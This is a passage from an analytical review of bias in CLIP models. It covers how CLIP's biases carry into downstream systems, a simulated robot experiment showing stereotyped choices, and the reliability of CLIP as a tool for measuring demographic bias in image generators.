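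The strongest of the 28 correlations, 0.61, was between ethnicity bias in the CLIP models and skin-tone bias in the finished systems. Its p-value was 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate link, because a correlation must then reach about 0.65 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.5, a test on ten models would fail to detect it roughly two times in three. However, a strong and general link would probably have shown up in the 28 tests.

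Ramos and colleagues also found that a CLIP model that did better on pictures of lighter-skinned people did not reliably lead to a system that answered questions about them more accurately.

They suggest that the systems become alike in training because each connecting network has to fit its output to the same unchanging language model. To test this, they computed the cosine between every two pictures in a set for each model, then compared the resulting lists across models. The average similarity between lists rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 afterwards, and all pairs of models became more alike.

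This is weaker evidence than it looks. If the researchers compared the lists by cosine too, a high value can arise without any shared pattern. For two unrelated lists with the same average m and standard deviation s, the expected cosine is about

m² / (m² + s²)

With the invented values m = 0.5 and s = 0.13, this is 0.94. If training made the system represent all pictures more similarly, raising m to 0.9 and lowering s to 0.07, it would be 0.994. A correlation between the lists subtracts the averages first, so it would show whether the models treat the same pictures as similar.

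The results also do not show that the bias of the original model is largely irrelevant, as Ramos and colleagues conclude. Their method can detect only differences between models. If all ten CLIP models linked nurses with women and passed this on to every finished system, the correlation could still be zero. A shared bias is plausible because the ten models learned from similar web captions.

The two studies are therefore compatible. An association score can predict a ranking based on the same embeddings, which is close to how people use CLIP for image search. But choosing the least biased of several CLIP models may do little to reduce bias in a system that then goes through much more training.

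Another result from Ramos and colleagues supports the developers' view that bias depends on the use, even when the model stays the same. They measured the bias of all 29 models on 4,614 pictures of people, then on groups of similar pictures within that set. The models' ranking by gender bias on the whole set correlated at 0.59 with their ranking on watermarked pictures, but at −0.01 with their ranking on sports pictures and −0.12 with their ranking on pictures with guitars. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on the guitar pictures. Some of this may be noise, since a group could have as few as about 100 pictures, but a company whose pictures were all of one kind would be unwise to rely on an overall score.

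### A robot sorting faces

In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022), Hundt, Agnew and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm whose control program combines CLIP with a network trained to pick up and place objects. They put CFD portraits on blocks and gave the robot commands such as "pack the criminal block in the brown box".

The robot chose Black men for "criminal" about 10 per cent more often than White men, and Latino men for "janitor" about 10 per cent more often than White men. For "doctor", it chose women of every group less often than men. Overall, it picked men about 8 per cent more often than women, and it picked Black women least often. Hundt and colleagues argue that a well-designed robot would refuse a command to find a criminal, because nothing in a portrait could justify a choice.

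The experiment tested the whole system, so it does not isolate CLIP's contribution. But the control network had learned to handle shapes and household objects, so any link between faces and the word "criminal" most likely came from CLIP. If so, some of CLIP's associations can persist in a system with other trained parts. The correlations between ten models could not have ruled this out. The simulation shows that the robot would act on a stereotype when told to, but it does not measure how often anyone would give such a command.

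### Using CLIP to measure other systems

Researchers also use CLIP to measure bias in image generators. Checking whether a generator draws most doctors as White men requires labeling the race and gender of thousands of faces. CLIP can do this quickly and without further training, but errors in its labels can distort the results.

Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, compared three programs for identifying gender and race in portraits. They had FLUX, an image generator, make portraits of men and women from six racial groups and treated the group named in the prompt as the right answer. CLIP identified gender perfectly but got race right only 84.8 per cent of the time, and the researchers wrote that it "struggles" with race. They repeated the comparison in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), using 1,832 faces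 from FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 and only four groups (White, Black, Asian and Indian). CLIP's accuracy on race was 95.3 per cent.

| Program | Race, six groups | Race, four groups |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 84.8% | 95.3% |
| FairFace classifier | 92.8% | 95.7% |
| DeepFace | 88.4% | 87.7% |

The difference probably comes from the two groups the researchers dropped, Latino and Middle Eastern. If CLIP was also 95.3 per cent accurate on the other four groups in the first test, and all six were equally common, its accuracy on those two must have averaged about 64 per cent. The FairFace classifier, too, often labelled these faces Indian, so Sambandham and Schön left both groups out of their later measurements. The higher score therefore reflects an easier set of categories and does not measure whether CLIP can count Latino or Middle Eastern people in generated pictures.

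Both scores may also overstate accuracy in practical use. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 rely partly on CLIP text encoders, so a face they generate for the prompt "Indian woman" may match CLIP's representation of that phrase more closely than a photograph would. Bias studies need to label faces generated from prompts like "a nurse", which are probably less typical than faces from prompts that name a race. On photographs from FairFace, CLIP's zero-shot classifier matched the label for only 58.3 per cent of White faces.

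Such errors can hide the bias that a study is looking for. Suppose CLIP labels a share s of White faces White, and wrongly does the same for a share f of all others. If the true share of White faces is w, the study will report

m = s·w + f·(1 − w)

In the developers' FairFace results, CLIP labelled 58.3 per cent of White faces as White. It also labelled 8.7 per cent of non-White faces as White, if the developers accepted any non-White label for a non-White face. At those rates, a generator that drew White people 80 per cent of the time would seem to do so only 48 per cent of the time. In studies of remedies, any real change in the share of White faces would appear about half as large. A researcher who knows both rates can calculate the true share, but finding them requires faces with known labels from the same generator.

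Some studies compare pictures directly instead of using labels. In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023), Ghosh and Caliskan used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 50 pictures for each of 136 prompts, then compared the pictures by the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. Pictures of "a person" were more similar to pictures of a man (0.64) than of a woman (0.59), and more similar to pictures of a person from Europe (0.71) than from Africa (0.43).

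Ghosh and Caliskan acknowledge that CLIP's embeddings are biased but defend using them on the grounds that Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses the same ones. This is doubtful because, as Wortsman noted, the second version of Stable Diffusion uses OpenCLIP rather than OpenAI's model. A generator of this type also needs only the text encoder, whereas comparing images requires the image encoder. Even using identical embeddings would not help, since a bias shared by the generator and the measure could distort the result without anyone noticing.

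Their check by eye is a better defence. They sorted pairs of pictures into five levels of similarity, and their ratings agreed closely with the cosines (a kappa of 0.84). This agreement supports the large gap between Europe and Africa more than the 0.05 gap between men and women, which is small enough for differences in framing or background to matter.

Researchers also use CLIP to check whether a generated picture fits its prompt. In *Embedding Arithmetic*, Sambandham and Schön rejected this score as circular because CLIP's text encoder had helped to make the pictures. They used three question-answering models with other text encoders instead. In their later study, they used the CLIP score but also asked people to compare the pictures. With FLUX, one method of making groups more diverse had lowered the score from 0.321 to 0.236, while their new method scored 0.318. People judged that the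 new method's pictures fitted the prompt better in 89 per cent of comparisons with the low-scoring method. They were almost evenly split when they compared the new method with others that had about the same CLIP score.
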